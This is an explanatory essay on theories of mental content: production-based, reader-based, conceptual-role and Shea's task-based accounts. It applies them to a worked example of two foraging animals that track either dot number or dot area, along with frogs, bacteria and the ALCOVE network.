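# How internal states get their content when processing strategies vary

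## How one internal state can be produced and used in several ways

A mental representation is a part of a mind, brain or machine that stands for something else, often something outside it. Much of cognitive science rests on this idea. A person who sees an approaching cab can hail it or step out of its way. The cab is in the street, but whatever guides the person's movements is inside the head, and the usual explanation is that something in the head is about the cab. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, traces the modern debate to the psychologist Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that directedness towards an object is what makes a phenomenon mental. According to Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, there is no agreed answer to how a physical state comes to be about one thing rather than another.

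On most proposals, an internal state's content depends on the state's causes and effects. But the same state can be produced in different ways and used by different later processes, and two systems can do the same task equally well in different ways. If causes and effects determine content, a theory of content has to specify which of these differences matter.

### The vocabulary

An internal state is any measurable condition inside a system, such as a pattern of firing in a patch of cortex or the activations of units in an artificial neural network. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) chose the term in *Use and usability* because it is neutral about whether a state represents anything. A state's content, if it has any, is what the state is about. In Shea's example, a thought about cooking dinner has the content that each person needs 150 g of pasta.

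The physical state that carries a content is its vehicle. Shea points out that the letters "barn" mean a farm building in English and "child" in Swedish, so one vehicle can have two contents, depending on how its readers process it. He thinks brains may work this way too. The same pattern of firing could represent a place when the surrounding circuits are set up one way, and an episode from the animal's past when they are set up another.

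A state's content also determines what counts as a mistake. Someone who sees a white wall lit by a hidden red lamp and takes it to be red is misrepresenting the wall. Martínez uses this case to show why a state's content cannot simply be whatever causes it. Red walls and white walls under red light both cause the state, so its content would be "red, or white and lit red", and the state could never be wrong.

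A state's functional role consists of its causes, its interactions with other states and its effects. Its producer is the process that brings it about, and its reader (philosophers often say "consumer") is the process that takes it as input. Tree rings have a producer but no reader inside the tree, which is why Martínez finds it awkward to call them representations. A reader doesn't have to understand anything. Shea notes that honeybees following another bee's dance to a food source need only a disposition to fly to the corresponding place.

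A processing strategy is the sequence of steps by which a system does a task. Martínez describes two ways a fielder could catch a ball. The fielder could estimate the ball's initial position and acceleration, compute where it will land and go there, or could run so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity. Shea holds that even when several procedures would give the same outputs for the same inputs, there is a fact about which one the system is using.

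### Carrying information, being usable, being used

Martínez separates the question of what makes something a representation at all from the question of what a given representation is about. Researchers use quite different standards for what counts as a representation. Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort these standards into three levels but do not rank them, because each suits some research projects and not others.

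At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it statistically depends on. Heart rate, for example, represents excitement. This standard is easy to apply, but it doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of objects, yet their visual system carries as much information about where the objects are as before. Level 1 also lets one state have many contents. Certain cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, which could be an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture. At Level 1, such a cell plausibly represents all three.

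Level 2 concerns whether the system could use the information. This depends on whether the information is relevant to the system's goals and in a workable format. The texture of a maze's walls is relevant to a rat looking for a place to climb out, but not to one looking for the way through. The retina's output contains enough information to identify an object, but in a format that requires elaborate further processing to extract it. Researchers usually test for a workable format by decoding, which means training a statistical model to predict some feature from the internal state. They often use only linear models, which do little more than take weighted sums, on the assumption that the next brain area could do as much.

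Error becomes possible at this level, but only given a hypothesis about the task. Baker and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that an electric outlet resembling a face triggers the same activity in the fusiform face area as a real face does. At Level 1 the activity correctly represents "a face or something face-like", but if the area's task is to help identify people, the same activity misrepresents the outlet.

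At Level 3, a state counts as a representation only if the system uses it. The evidence for use comes mostly from intervention, changing or removing the state to see what depends on it. When a monkey judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, many of its neurons carry information about direction. Interventions on one visual area, MT, alter the monkey's decisions, which is a crucial part of the case that MT represents motion. Showing that a state is used still does not settle what it represents. Small dark moving spots trigger activity in a frog's optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, and that activity drives the frog's strike at prey. Researchers have disputed for decades whether the activity represents "frog food" or "small moving object".

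### A worked example: counting dots or measuring them

Imagine an animal that forages among displays of dots. It has an internal state R, which takes the value *n* when the animal sees *n* dots. There are at least two ways to build such an animal. A counter registers each dot and adds them up. An area-measurer adds up the surface that the dots cover and divides by 2 cm². For a display of *N* dots, each covering *a* cm², the two producers give

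- counter: R = *N*
- area-measurer: R = *N* × *a* / 2

The two values are equal when *a* = 2, so if every dot covered 2 cm², nobody could tell the animals apart by comparing their values of R or by watching what they do with it. With larger dots, it would be possible to tell them apart.

| Display | Total area | R in the counter | R in the area-measurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dots of 2 cm² | 6 cm² | 3 | 3 |
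| Five dots of 2 cm² | 10 cm² | 5 | 5 |
| Three dots of 3 cm² | 9 cm² | 3 | 4.5 |
| Four dots of 3 cm² | 12 cm² | 4 | 6 |

Two mechanisms could then read R. One compares R for two displays and sends the animal to the display with the larger value. The other ends foraging when R reaches 5.

The counter chooses five small dots over four large ones (R is 5 against 4), while the area-measurer chooses the four large ones (6 against 5). Both choose four large dots over three large dots (4 against 3 for the counter, 6 against 4.5 for the area-measurer), because the comparing reader uses only the order of the two values. The stopping reader responds to the value itself, so when four large dots are in view, the counter keeps foraging and the area-measurer quits. Whether a difference in how R is produced shows in behaviour therefore depends on which reader is using R and which displays the animal meets.

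Two candidates for what R represents are "there are R dots" and "the dots cover 2R cm²". When there are four large dots covering 12 cm², the area-measurer's R = 6 is false on the first reading and true on the second. The counter's R = 4 is true on the first reading and false on the second, which would put the area at 8 cm². It is also not obvious from outside which animal has made a mistake. If the dots are food, four large ones are a bigger meal than five small ones, so the area-measurer that stopped early may have stopped at the right time.

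The three levels also do not determine whether R represents number or area. As long as each dot covers 2 cm², R carries perfect information about both quantities, each is relevant to foraging, and both readers use R.

Real animals face the same overlap between number and other quantities. *Electrophysiological Comparison of Cumulative Area and Non-Symbolic Number Judgments* gives the example of a classroom where the children outnumber the adults but the adults take up more space. Experimenters cannot fully remove the overlap because, as *Continuous or discrete magnitudes?* points out, no set of displays differs only in number. Total surface area is also a realistic choice for the second strategy. *Continuous versus discrete quantity discrimination in dune snail* reports that, in the species studied so far, animals use total surface area more often than any other non-numerical cue to tell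 quantities apart.

Honeybees provide a similar example, though with different cues. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (2021), MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues trained twenty bees to prefer displays with more shapes, or with fewer, while keeping the total black area constant. On new shapes, the bees followed the rule in 71.3% of their choices. The researchers then tested two shapes against three, with the two shapes having a longer total edge, covering a wider region and alternating more between light and dark. The bees now followed the number rule in only 36.7% of their choices, so they had apparently learned these other cues. Yet *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee* describes an earlier matching task in which bees picked the pattern with the right number of dots even when the experimenters had equalised areas or edge lengths. The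 strategy evidently can vary within a species.

Something like R also exists in nervous systems. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, recorded monkey neurons whose activity varied in a graded way with the number of elements in view, from 2 to 32, whatever their size, density or colour. Responses in the early visual cortex of humans also rise with number, but *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* proposes that they follow contrast energy, a measure of how much an image varies between light and dark. Contrast energy closely tracks number when contrast is fixed, so a researcher who saw only the rising curve could not tell which of the two the responses followed.

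### The puzzle as an argument

The dot example is a case of a general problem:

1. Functional role fixes content.
2. Functional role includes how a state comes about and how later processes read it.
3. Production and reading can differ between systems that do the same task by different strategies.
4. So either content differs with strategy too, or something less than the whole role fixes it.

Few writers on the subject would reject the first premise outright. Shea says that content must depend somehow on how a representation arises in response to input, how it interacts with other representations and what behaviour results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, likewise take content to depend on both a state's causes and its effects, and cite Daniel Dennett's remark that a state's content is "a function of its function in the system".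 A theorist may want to add relations to the environment, but the argument would still hold, because the counter and the area-measurer can be surrounded by exactly the same dots.

For the third premise, Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two strategies don't even have the same intermediate states. A child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One circuit for the task checks whether the shapes match and whether the facial expressions match, then compares the results. It contains a state that plausibly means "same expression". Another circuit also checks the shapes, but computes the final answer in one step from all four items. The two circuits give the same answer for every possible input. No single component of the second circuit stands for the match between the faces, and Geiger and colleagues suggest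 that one might not want to explain a child's success with this method by saying that the child represents that match.

A state's role consists of how it is produced and how it is used. If role fixes content, states with the same role must have the same content, but states with different roles can also share a content, just as 3 and −3 have the same square. The conclusion therefore leaves two options for the counter and the area-measurer, which differ in how the state is produced: the contents may be different or the same. If they are the same, some differences in role don't affect content, and a theory of content must specify which ones. Theorists already disagree about whether production or use should carry more weight.

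### Four possible answers

One answer is that content changes with strategy, so R = 4 means four dots in the animal that counts and 8 cm² of dots in the animal that measures area. On this view, the two animals' states never had the same content, even in the years when all dots were the same size and the animals behaved identically. This fits the view of Geiger and colleagues that a state's content depends on the algorithm the system implements. It also means that researchers have to discover the strategy before they can say what a state represents, for instance with an experiment that makes one way of doing the task unavailable.

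Content might instead depend only on what the strategies have in common. Both animals have a state that rises as dots of the familiar kind are added, and both have readers that treat a higher value as more. R could then mean something like "this much of the stuff", whether the animal arrives at it by counting or by measuring. Baker and colleagues mention a similar case, a state with the content "there is a cat" whether the cat is seen, felt or heard. Anyone who gives this answer has to say how finely to describe what the strategies share, because "dots", "area" and "food" may all fit.

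Content may also be indeterminate between the candidates, so that the facts fit "four dots" and "8 cm² of dots" equally well. Indeterminacy is different from ignorance. An observer who has seen the animal tested only with small dots does not know how it arrives at R, and testing it with large ones would help. If the content is indeterminate, nothing would favour one candidate over the other even after every such test, with the strategy and all its effects known. An animal that measures area and is in state R = 6 when shown four large dots would then be neither plainly right nor plainly wrong.

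The remaining answer is that the investigator's purposes determine which content R has. A physiologist tracing how light on the retina leads to R might describe it as a measure of area, while an ecologist asking why the animal leaves a patch when it does might describe it as a count of food items, and neither would be mistaken. Hacohen (2024) similarly argues that natural facts alone cannot single out one of a neural state's several candidate contents, so subjective considerations help constitute what the state represents. Martínez states the opposing demand that a theory should specify what activity represents for the cognitive system that hosts it, not only for the scientists who study it.

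## Whether content comes from what produces a state, what reads it, or both

If the counter and the area-measurer share a content, then some differences in functional role make no difference to content. Many attempts to say which differences these are rely on biological function, meaning what a part of an organism is for. A heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts that pumped blood helped their owners to survive, and it keeps that function even when it fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, theories that apply this idea to the mind hold that contents depend at least partly on functions. But R's producer and R's readers both have functions, and theorists who agree that function matters disagree about which of these functions fixes content.

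### Content from the producer

One tradition starts from the thought that a state represents what it indicates. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske gave this thought a strict form. On his account, as *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains, a signal carries information about a property only if the two vary together in a lawlike way. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* writes the requirement as a probability of 1: given the signal, the thing signalled must be there. For the dots, that would be

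P(three dots | R = 3) = 1.

The requirement makes error impossible, for the same reason as in the case of the white wall under a red lamp. If a counter is shown four dots, misses one in shadow and enters the state R = 3, that state carries at best the information "three dots, or four with one in shadow", which is true.

Functions solve this problem, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Karen Neander built a theory on this idea in 2017. According to Collier's *Seeing Past Causes*, the theory holds that a state simpler than a full-blown thought represents whatever it is supposed to be caused by, and nothing else, where its function determines what is supposed to cause it. The counter's ancestors foraged well because three dots put them into R = 3 and four dots put them into R = 4, so R = 3 has the function of being caused by three dots. When four dots with one in shadow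 put the animal into R = 3, the state occurs without that cause, and the animal misrepresents the display.

In the area-measurer, R rose with both the number of dots and their total area while every dot covered 2 cm². But enlarging the dots without adding any would have raised R, and replacing four dots with eight of half the area would have left it unchanged. Area therefore caused R to rise, so R = 4 means 8 cm² of dots in this animal and four dots in the counter, however reliably number and area occur together.

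Collier contrasts Neander's theory, which is about causes, with a version on which R represents whatever it has the function of varying with, and points out that the two ascribe different contents. The dot animals suggest one way this could happen. If every dot has an area of 2 cm², R varies perfectly with both number and area in both animals, so the second version needs some further fact to determine whether R represents number or area.

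But the causal test that favoured area over number also favours the pattern of light on the retina over area. If the dots are replaced with larger ones further away, so that the same light falls on the retina, a simple area-measurer's R won't change. Shea (2013) describes the general difficulty in *Naturalising Representational Content*. A state that roughly correlates with predators may correlate more tightly with a certain shadow on the retina, though the predator is the more plausible content. A defender of the test can answer that many producers correct for distance, so many different retinal patterns will lead to R = 4, and what these patterns share is the area of the dots. I find this a good answer for animals that make the correction, but it doesn't apply to those that don't.

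A single animal could also have two producers. Suppose it counts displays of up to five dots, measures the area of more crowded ones, and records either result in the same R. The comparing reader receives R = 5 from a counted display and R = 6 from a measured one, and sends the animal to the second. On the production account, the animal has judged 12 cm² to be more than five dots, which is not an intelligible comparison. One could treat the two mechanisms as parts of a single producer whose function is to respond to the amount of food. But the counter and the area-measurer could be treated the same way, and their contents would then no longer differ.

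### Content from the reader

Ruth Millikan's theory, first set out in 1984, starts with what reads a state. A state represents the condition under which its reader's use of it normally succeeds. "Normally" here refers to the conditions that explain why the reader's ancestors did well by responding as they did, even if those conditions were rare. An animal that bolts at every rustle is usually reacting to the wind, but the habit survived because of the few times when there was a predator. The theory can therefore accommodate the idea that a state indicating only a small chance of a predator may still plausibly be about predators, which Shea counts against simple correlational accounts.

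Vervet monkeys, a standard example, run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. According to *Teleosemantics*, these responses determine what each call represents, because a call is true in the circumstance where the response to it would help the monkey survive. Climbing a tree helps when there is a leopard, so the leopard alarm represents a leopard. Climbing helps the listener whether the caller saw spots, heard a growl or caught a smell, so a change in how callers detect leopards would not change the call's content.

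The two accounts disagree more sharply about certain bacteria that carry tiny magnets called magnetosomes. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets align the bacteria with the earth's magnetic field, and swimming along it takes them down, away from surface water whose oxygen is harmful to them. The magnets respond to magnetic north, but the swimming mechanism succeeds when it reaches water with little oxygen. So, as *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* puts it, magnetosomes direct the bacteria away from oxygen and not towards north. If an experimenter holds a bar magnet nearby and the bacteria swim up to the surface, a production theorist will see no misrepresentation, because the magnetosome has responded to the local field exactly as it should. Millikan's account does count this as misrepresentation, because the safe water is in the other direction.

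To apply this to R, we need to know what its reader is for, which the dot example left open. If the animal stops foraging at R = 5 because 10 cm² of food fills its stomach, then R = *n* represents 2*n* cm² of food in both the counter and the area-measurer. With four dots of 3 cm², the area-measurer's R = 6 is true and the counter's R = 4 is false, even though the counter has counted correctly. If the animal is instead collecting one dot for each of its five young, R represents a number of dots in both animals. The area-measurer, which stops at R = 6 with four dots, has then made a mistake that leaves one of the young unfed.

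So on this account, changing the producer need not change the content. A mutation could replace the counting mechanism with the area-measuring one, and R would keep its meaning as long as the reader still needed the same thing. The new mechanism might produce R more or less accurately than the old one.

The drawback is that a state can represent something its producer cannot detect. Nothing in the process that turns the bacterium's magnet responds to oxygen. Millikan's supporters can reply that instruments often work this way. A barometer needle responds to air pressure, but a sailor deciding whether to leave harbour uses it as a sign of storms.

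Work in the philosophy of neuroscience has also emphasised use, though not always in Millikan's sense. One can hold that representations are for users without holding that the user's evolutionary history settles their content. Rosa Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, distinguishes patterns of neural activity that merely vary with something of interest from states that play a functional role, such as carrying information for a user. She suggests that the second notion might connect facts about mechanism with facts about psychology. Other philosophers don't quite describe her "Putting Representations to Use", also from 2022, as a reader-based theory, though its title suggests one. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, cites it for the idea that a state's causal role explains its representational role. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*,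 give it as an example of pragmatism about both vehicles and contents, roughly the view that the purposes of an explanation help determine what counts as a representation and what it is about.

### One state, several readers

Having two readers of R is harmless if both have the same needs. But suppose that the comparing reader guides the animal's own feeding, which goes well when the animal picks the display with more food by area, while the stopping reader makes sure that there is one dot for each of the young. An area-measurer sees four dots of 3 cm² each and goes into R = 6. This serves the comparing reader well, since there are 12 cm² of food, but it serves the stopping reader badly, since there are only four dots.

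We could say that R = 6 represents both conditions together, "six dots covering 12 cm²". That is false of the display, so a state that guided the feeding choice well counts as a misrepresentation. Or R = 6 could represent either condition, "six dots or 12 cm²". That is true, so the mistake that left one of the young hungry no longer counts as a misrepresentation. The hidden dot exposed the same defect in Dretske's early theory, where a content containing "or" made every error count as correct.

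A third option is to let R have one content for each reader. Hacohen calls this sort of thing "content multiplicity" and compares it to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. I think this is the most natural view for a reader theorist, but it has problems. "What does R represent?" has no answer until someone specifies a reader. A state early in the visual system might also feed circuits for steering the eyes, grasping, recognising objects and keeping balance, each succeeding under somewhat different conditions. Such a state could have many contents, and it would acquire another whenever a new reader evolved to use it.

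The last possibility is that one reader determines the content, but it is hard to find a reason for choosing any particular one. The oldest reader may now be unimportant, and the reader that matters most for survival may change with the season.

### The frog's prey detector

The dispute over what the frog's prey detector represents is also about whether content comes from what produces a state or from what reads it. In a pond, the small, dark, moving things that trigger the detector are mostly insects. But a frog will also strike at lead pellets sent past it, and it can swallow enough to harm itself.

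When a frog strikes at a pellet, its brain has misrepresented the pellet if its detector represents flies, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things. The detector exists because it helped frogs to eat, but that history doesn't settle which of the two it represents. In the ponds where frogs evolved, the frogs that struck at flies were the same ones that struck at small, dark, moving things, so selection would have gone the same way under either description. Shea mentions a related worry about informational theories, which struggle to exclude contents like "it's a fly or a moving black dot". PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes the lack of determinate functions as the main objection to teleological theories.

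The objection seems to me weaker than it looks, because the frog's history leaves open only which of two questions determines content, and each question has a fairly definite answer. The first is which property set off the frog's strikes. The answer is being small, dark and moving rather than being nutritious, since the frog would not have noticed a motionless fly. The second is which property made the strikes worth making. The answer is being nutritious rather than being dark, since a pale insect would have fed the frog as well and a dark pebble would not have fed it at all. Neander's formula relies on the first question, so striking at the pellet is not an error, while Millikan's relies on the second, so it is.

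Each answer leaves content partly indeterminate. The reader's success could depend on the presence of food, an insect or something digestible, and the producer could be responding to an object or to a moving shadow. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, admits that what selection has selected for is often indeterminate, but argues that the indeterminacy is local. A theorist may be unable to tell whether a frog represents an insect or food, but can still dismiss the idea that it represents the weather.

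*Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini 2018) offers a definition of sensory representation that requires both production and reading. A sensory state S represents that P if a function of the system is to produce S in such a way that S carries information that P and can guide behaviour with respect to P. S carries information that P if it raises the probability of P. If the system produces S when P is not the case, it misrepresents. Their example of a content is a small dark spot moving to the left. The definition usefully excludes states that nothing uses and states that indicate nothing, but it doesn't obviously settle which of the frog's two candidates is the content. In a pond, the detector's activity raises the probability of both a small dark moving thing and food, and it guides behaviour towards both. The same problem arises for number and area when all the dots are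 the same size. Thomson and Piccinini mainly aim to show that neuroscientists observe representations in the laboratory, and a definition can serve that purpose without resolving every dispute about what those representations are about.

### Content from the whole role

Both accounts so far use only part of a state's role, while conceptual role semantics uses much more of it. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) describes conceptual role as how an expression causally interacts with others in reasoning and deliberation, and so mediates between sensory input and behaviour. His theory concerns thoughts that have parts, rather like sentences, so applying it to R extends it.

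His clearest example is a symbol for "if … then" in an internal language. A thinker has stored the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". If the thinker also stores "Felix is a cat", they tend to add "Felix is an animal". If they store "Felix is not an animal", they tend to add "Felix is not a cat". If they want to know whether Felix is an animal, they start looking for "Felix is a cat". An arrow that does all this means "if … then". It is hard to see how a production theorist would explain the arrow's meaning, since there are no "ifs" in the environment for it to respond to.

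The account also explains why people can think about one thing in two ways. Cicero and Tully were the same man, but someone who knows only that Cicero was an orator can't conclude that Tully was. The two names connect to different beliefs, so they have different roles. In his later encyclopedia entry, *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) says that a role includes counterfactual uses as well as actual ones. The counter and the area-measurer therefore have different roles even if neither ever encounters a dot of the wrong size, because they would respond differently if they did.

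Dretske objected that no amount of processing can turn meaningless states into meaningful ones, just as turning the crank faster can't make ice cream without cream. Block agrees that relations to the world are needed and adds them as a second factor. On his view, conceptual role, which is confined to what happens inside the thinker, gives one aspect of meaning, and some theory of reference gives the other. Gilbert Harman preferred a single conceptual role that extends to the objects a thinker perceives and acts on. Block suspects that the difference is merely verbal. Neither version settles what R represents in the case of the dots. Block says that the exact nature of the external factor doesn't matter for his purposes, but the production and reading accounts disagree about whether that factor connects R to number or to area.

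### The holism objection

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed the best-known objection to such theories in 1992. It goes, in outline:

1. Every causal and inferential connection that a state has helps to fix its content.
2. So two states that differ in any connection differ in content.
3. The states at the other end of those connections get their contents in the same way, so a difference in one place changes contents throughout the network.
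4. Any two subjects differ in some connection, because they believe different things or do some task by different strategies.
5. So two subjects hardly ever share a content.
6. But psychology, communication and disagreement all depend on shared contents.
7. So the first premise is false.

Without the third step, the damage might be limited. Shea explains this step in terms of concepts. If C's identity depends partly on its link to D, and D's depends on further links, then C's identity depends on the entire network. Block gives an everyday example of the fourth step. Suppose you would infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and I would not. On the strict view, we mean different things by "tiger", and by "zoo" and "stripe" if those connect to it, and we can't even disagree about whether tigers are dangerous.

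Strategies make matters worse, since they vary in trivial ways. Two counters that differ only in whether they go through the dots from the left or the right would have different contents, which nobody wants. A precise theory can be just as strict. On Hartry Field's version, as Block reports it, two sentences have the same role exactly when they are equally probable given any other sentence, so a slight difference in one conditional probability gives them different roles.

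**Only some connections count.** Block never accepted the first premise in full. He calls conceptual role total causal role "abstractly described", and compares it with the culinary role of herring, which leaves out any effects herring have that are irrelevant to cooking. Likewise, if you reason from *x* to *y* more slowly than I do, we needn't mean different things. He also describes a calculator that takes in 3 + 4 in decimal notation, does the sum in binary and displays 7. If we ignore the translation steps, the decimal and binary expressions have the same computational role.

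That rules out speed and notation, and probably left-to-right counting, but it is harder to say which of the remaining connections count toward content. Christopher Peacocke proposed in 1992 that each concept has a privileged set of them. Shea lists what such a set would have to be: necessary for having the concept, shared by most people who have it, and detailed enough to distinguish it from other concepts. These requirements conflict. Block thinks that if we keep only inferences that look true by definition, and leave out ones like "probably able to purr", then "cat" and "dog" end up with the same meaning. If we put purring back in, we exclude people who have never heard a cat purr from having the concept. Psychologists have also found that people seldom use concepts as if they had definitions, and rely much more on typical examples. Shea concludes that the approach has not had much success,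 except perhaps with logical words such as "if".

Theorists must also choose whether to describe how people do reason or how they should. Block asks, but doesn't settle, whether a role should include well-known fallacies, like the gambler's belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. If it shouldn't, a gambler and a statistician may share more contents than their behaviour suggests.

For the dot animals, choosing which connections count toward content means taking a side in the earlier dispute. The animals share a content if the connections from R to its readers count and those leading into R don't. If those leading into R count, the animals' contents differ. Someone who answers the holism objection by selecting connections therefore still needs a reason for the selection.

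Block guesses that a science of meaning should stop asking whether contents are the same or different and work with degrees of similarity along many dimensions. He compares this to decision theory, which avoided several puzzles by replacing all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. Two people with slightly different beliefs about tigers would then have very similar tiger-thoughts, and a psychological generalisation could be approximately true of both. This denies the sixth premise, since explanation would no longer require people to share exactly the same content.

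How similar two states are depends on what reads them. Suppose there are ten displays, with one to five dots of either 2 cm² or 3 cm². The counter and the area-measurer have the same value of R for the five displays of small dots and for none of the others, so they agree half the time. But if we compare the displays in pairs to see which has the higher R, or whether they tie, the animals agree on 37 of the 45 pairs, or 82%. Their states are therefore rather alike for the comparing reader and much less alike for the stopping reader, and neither figure is the single correct measure of similarity. Thoughts are harder to compare, because we can't measure overlap between your connections and mine until we know which of your states correspond to which of mine. If we match them by content, we assume what we were trying to explain. We can match the dot animals' states through the displays they both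 see, but that again brings in relations to the world, which a role confined to the head leaves out.

### Which answers the accounts support

The production account supports the first of the four answers, that content changes with strategy, but only when the strategies respond to different properties. For example, two counters that start from opposite ends can both respond to the number of items, so their states can have the same content.

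The reading account leads to the second answer, content in common, if R's readers need the same thing in both animals. If readers within one animal need different things, it leads either to several contents at once or to the third answer, indeterminacy. Letting the investigator choose the relevant reader to avoid both outcomes amounts to adopting the fourth answer. Cao's view may also fall under the fourth answer, if Mace and Roskies classify it correctly.

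The whole-role account, taken strictly, gives the first answer in an extreme form, since even trivial differences in strategy change content. If only some connections count, it can give the first or second answer, depending on which ones count. Block's graded version fits none of the four answers very well. On that version, the counter and the area-measurer have somewhat similar contents, and whether they are similar enough depends on the generalisation a psychologist wants to apply to both.

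## Content as what explains success at a task

Shea ties content to a whole system's success at a task, not just to the function of a state's producer or reader. A rat gets back to food because it correctly represents where the food is, and ends up somewhere else if it misrepresents the location. Shea holds that a theory of content has to make sense of how representation explains success and failure in this way. He gives little weight to intuitions about what a frog's retina or a patch of cortex represents. He also limits the theory to low-level states, such as those that guide a reaching hand, and leaves beliefs, desires and conscious experience to other theories.

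### Tasks and correlations

The theory starts with what a system achieves. An outcome F is a task function of a system S if it meets two conditions. First, S must produce F robustly, that is, in response to a range of inputs and under a range of relevant outside conditions. For example, someone reaching for a target still reaches it if an experimenter moves it during their eye movement, even though they don't notice the change. Second, F's past effects must help to explain why S still produces F. F may have helped S's ancestors survive, earned S rewards that it learned from, or kept S alive. Deliberate design can take the place of this history, but Shea sets designed systems aside because a designer's intentions already have content.

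His simplest example is a robot that runs along a line and stops at a power source, where it recharges. The robot has four registers. Register *r* varies with its position, *t* holds the location of the power source, δ is the difference *t* − *r*, and *a* turns δ into a speed for the wheels. If the source is at 10 and the robot is at 4, δ is 6 and the robot moves forward. At 10, δ is 0 and it stops. If someone pushes it to 13, δ is −3 and it backs up. Reaching the source is a task function because the robot gets there from many starting points and would have run out of power long ago if it hadn't.

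The registers help because they correlate with things outside the robot. Shea defines the kind of correlation a system can exploit as follows. An item *a* in state F carries exploitable correlational information about *b* being in state G if, throughout some region,

P(G*b* | F*a*) > P(G*b*)

and a single underlying reason explains why. (A state that lowers the probability throughout the region also counts.) The "single reason" clause rules out lucky extrapolation. Suppose that a certain shade of green on meat comes from a harmful bacterium, and that the same shade on leaves happens to go with a plant toxin. Someone who learns to avoid green meat and then avoids green leaves too will be right, but only by accident. Unlike Dretske's early requirement of a probability of 1, a raised probability leaves room for error.

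Correlations like this are common. Register *r* correlates with the robot's position, but also with activity in its sensors and, if there is a lamp at one end of the bench, with the brightness of the light. To identify which correlations determine content, Shea defines "unmediated explanatory information", or UE information, as the exploitable correlational information carried by a system's components that directly explains how the system performs its task functions by running an algorithm over those components. Explaining this performance means explaining how the outcome became established, how the system produces it robustly, or both. A component that carries UE information about a condition represents that condition.

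"Directly" means without relying on a further correlation. The link between *r* and brightness helps explain the robot's success only if we add that brightness varies with position. The link between *r* and position helps explain it without that addition, so *r* represents position.

Shea also offers a test, which he regards as fallible evidence and not as part of the definition. The test is to strengthen or weaken one correlation while holding everything else fixed, and see how much the system's success changes. If *r* matched the robot's position 100% of the time instead of 95%, the robot would reach the source more often. A tighter match with brightness would help less, since brightness is an imperfect guide to position.

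These conditions are meant to be sufficient for content but not necessary. Shea has a separate condition for states such as the rat's cognitive map, whose structure mirrors the structure of what they represent. But he doesn't think every useful mechanism has content. He denies that the magnetic bacteria have it, at least as philosophers usually describe them, because the field turns the magnet and the magnet turns the cell, and talk of representation adds nothing to that explanation.

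### Same task, different algorithm

In this theory, content depends on strategy because UE information has to explain success through the algorithm the system actually runs. Shea illustrates this with ALCOVE, a neural network model from 1992 that sorts objects into categories. Its input units respond to features such as brightness and size. After training, each unit in the middle layer responds to a particular object, and the output units respond to categories. So ALCOVE first identifies the object and then maps it to a category.

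We can compare ALCOVE with an imaginary network that adds up the features typical of category A (bright, large and round) and assigns an object to A if it has at least two of them.

| Object | Category | Middle state in ALCOVE | Middle state in the adding network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, large, round | A | object 1 | three A-like features |
| Bright, large, square | A | object 2 | two A-like features |
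| Bright, small, round | A | object 3 | two A-like features |
| Dim, large, square | B | object 4 | one A-like feature |
| Dim, small, round | B | object 5 | one A-like feature |
| Dim, small, square | B | object 6 | no A-like features |

Both networks sort all six objects correctly, and their inputs and outputs have the same contents. But their middle states need different contents, because we could not explain either network's success with the contents in the other's column. ALCOVE never adds up features, and the adding network goes into the same state for objects 2 and 3. The difference would show in behaviour if the networks were given a new object that was bright, small and square. It has only one A-like feature, so the adding network would assign it to B. A network that sorted by resemblance to familiar objects would probably choose A, because two of the three familiar objects that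 differ from the new one in a single feature are in A.

Shea's test doesn't settle what ALCOVE's middle layer represents. The network still sorts correctly if it mistakes object 2 for object 3, because both belong in category A. Strengthening a middle unit's correlation with its object would therefore improve the sorting exactly as much as strengthening its correlation with the category. Shea chooses the object, arguing that if the middle and output layers both represented the category, the explanation would leave out a step the network takes. This seems reasonable, but it requires judging which of two explanations is better, and critics such as Frances Egan would say that such judgments depend on the scientist's interests.

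Suppose the counter and the area-measurer both came to choose the display with the higher R because doing so got them more food by area. The correlation between R and area then explains their success directly, while the correlation between R and number explains it only with the added assumption that all the dots are the same size. So the theory seems to imply that R represents area in both animals, even the one that counts. The states leading up to R would still differ, since the counter's register individual dots and the area-measurer's register stretches of surface. A change of strategy can therefore change what the intermediate states represent without changing what the final state represents.

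### A number register for sights and sounds

Adults, infants and many other animals can estimate how many items they have just seen or heard. Their precision depends on the ratio between the numbers, so telling 5 from 10 is easier than telling 15 from 20. Shea cites evidence that a single register in the parietal cortex records the number of items, whether they are objects, taps, flashes or tones.

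He imagines people who have learned, for money, to report the number of shapes in a picture by pressing a button that many times, and the number of tones in a sequence by moving a slider. One register records the number of items, and a second records whether they were shapes or tones. The same activity in the number register then leads to four presses after four shapes, and to the fourth position on the slider after four tones.

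Shea thinks this activity means "four items" in both cases, rather than "four shapes" in the first and "four tones" in the second. The other register already records what kind of items they are, and a shared content explains how people can judge whether they heard more tones than they saw dots. Even if these people were never given seven items during training, the activity level for seven would still represent seven, because it belongs to the same scale.

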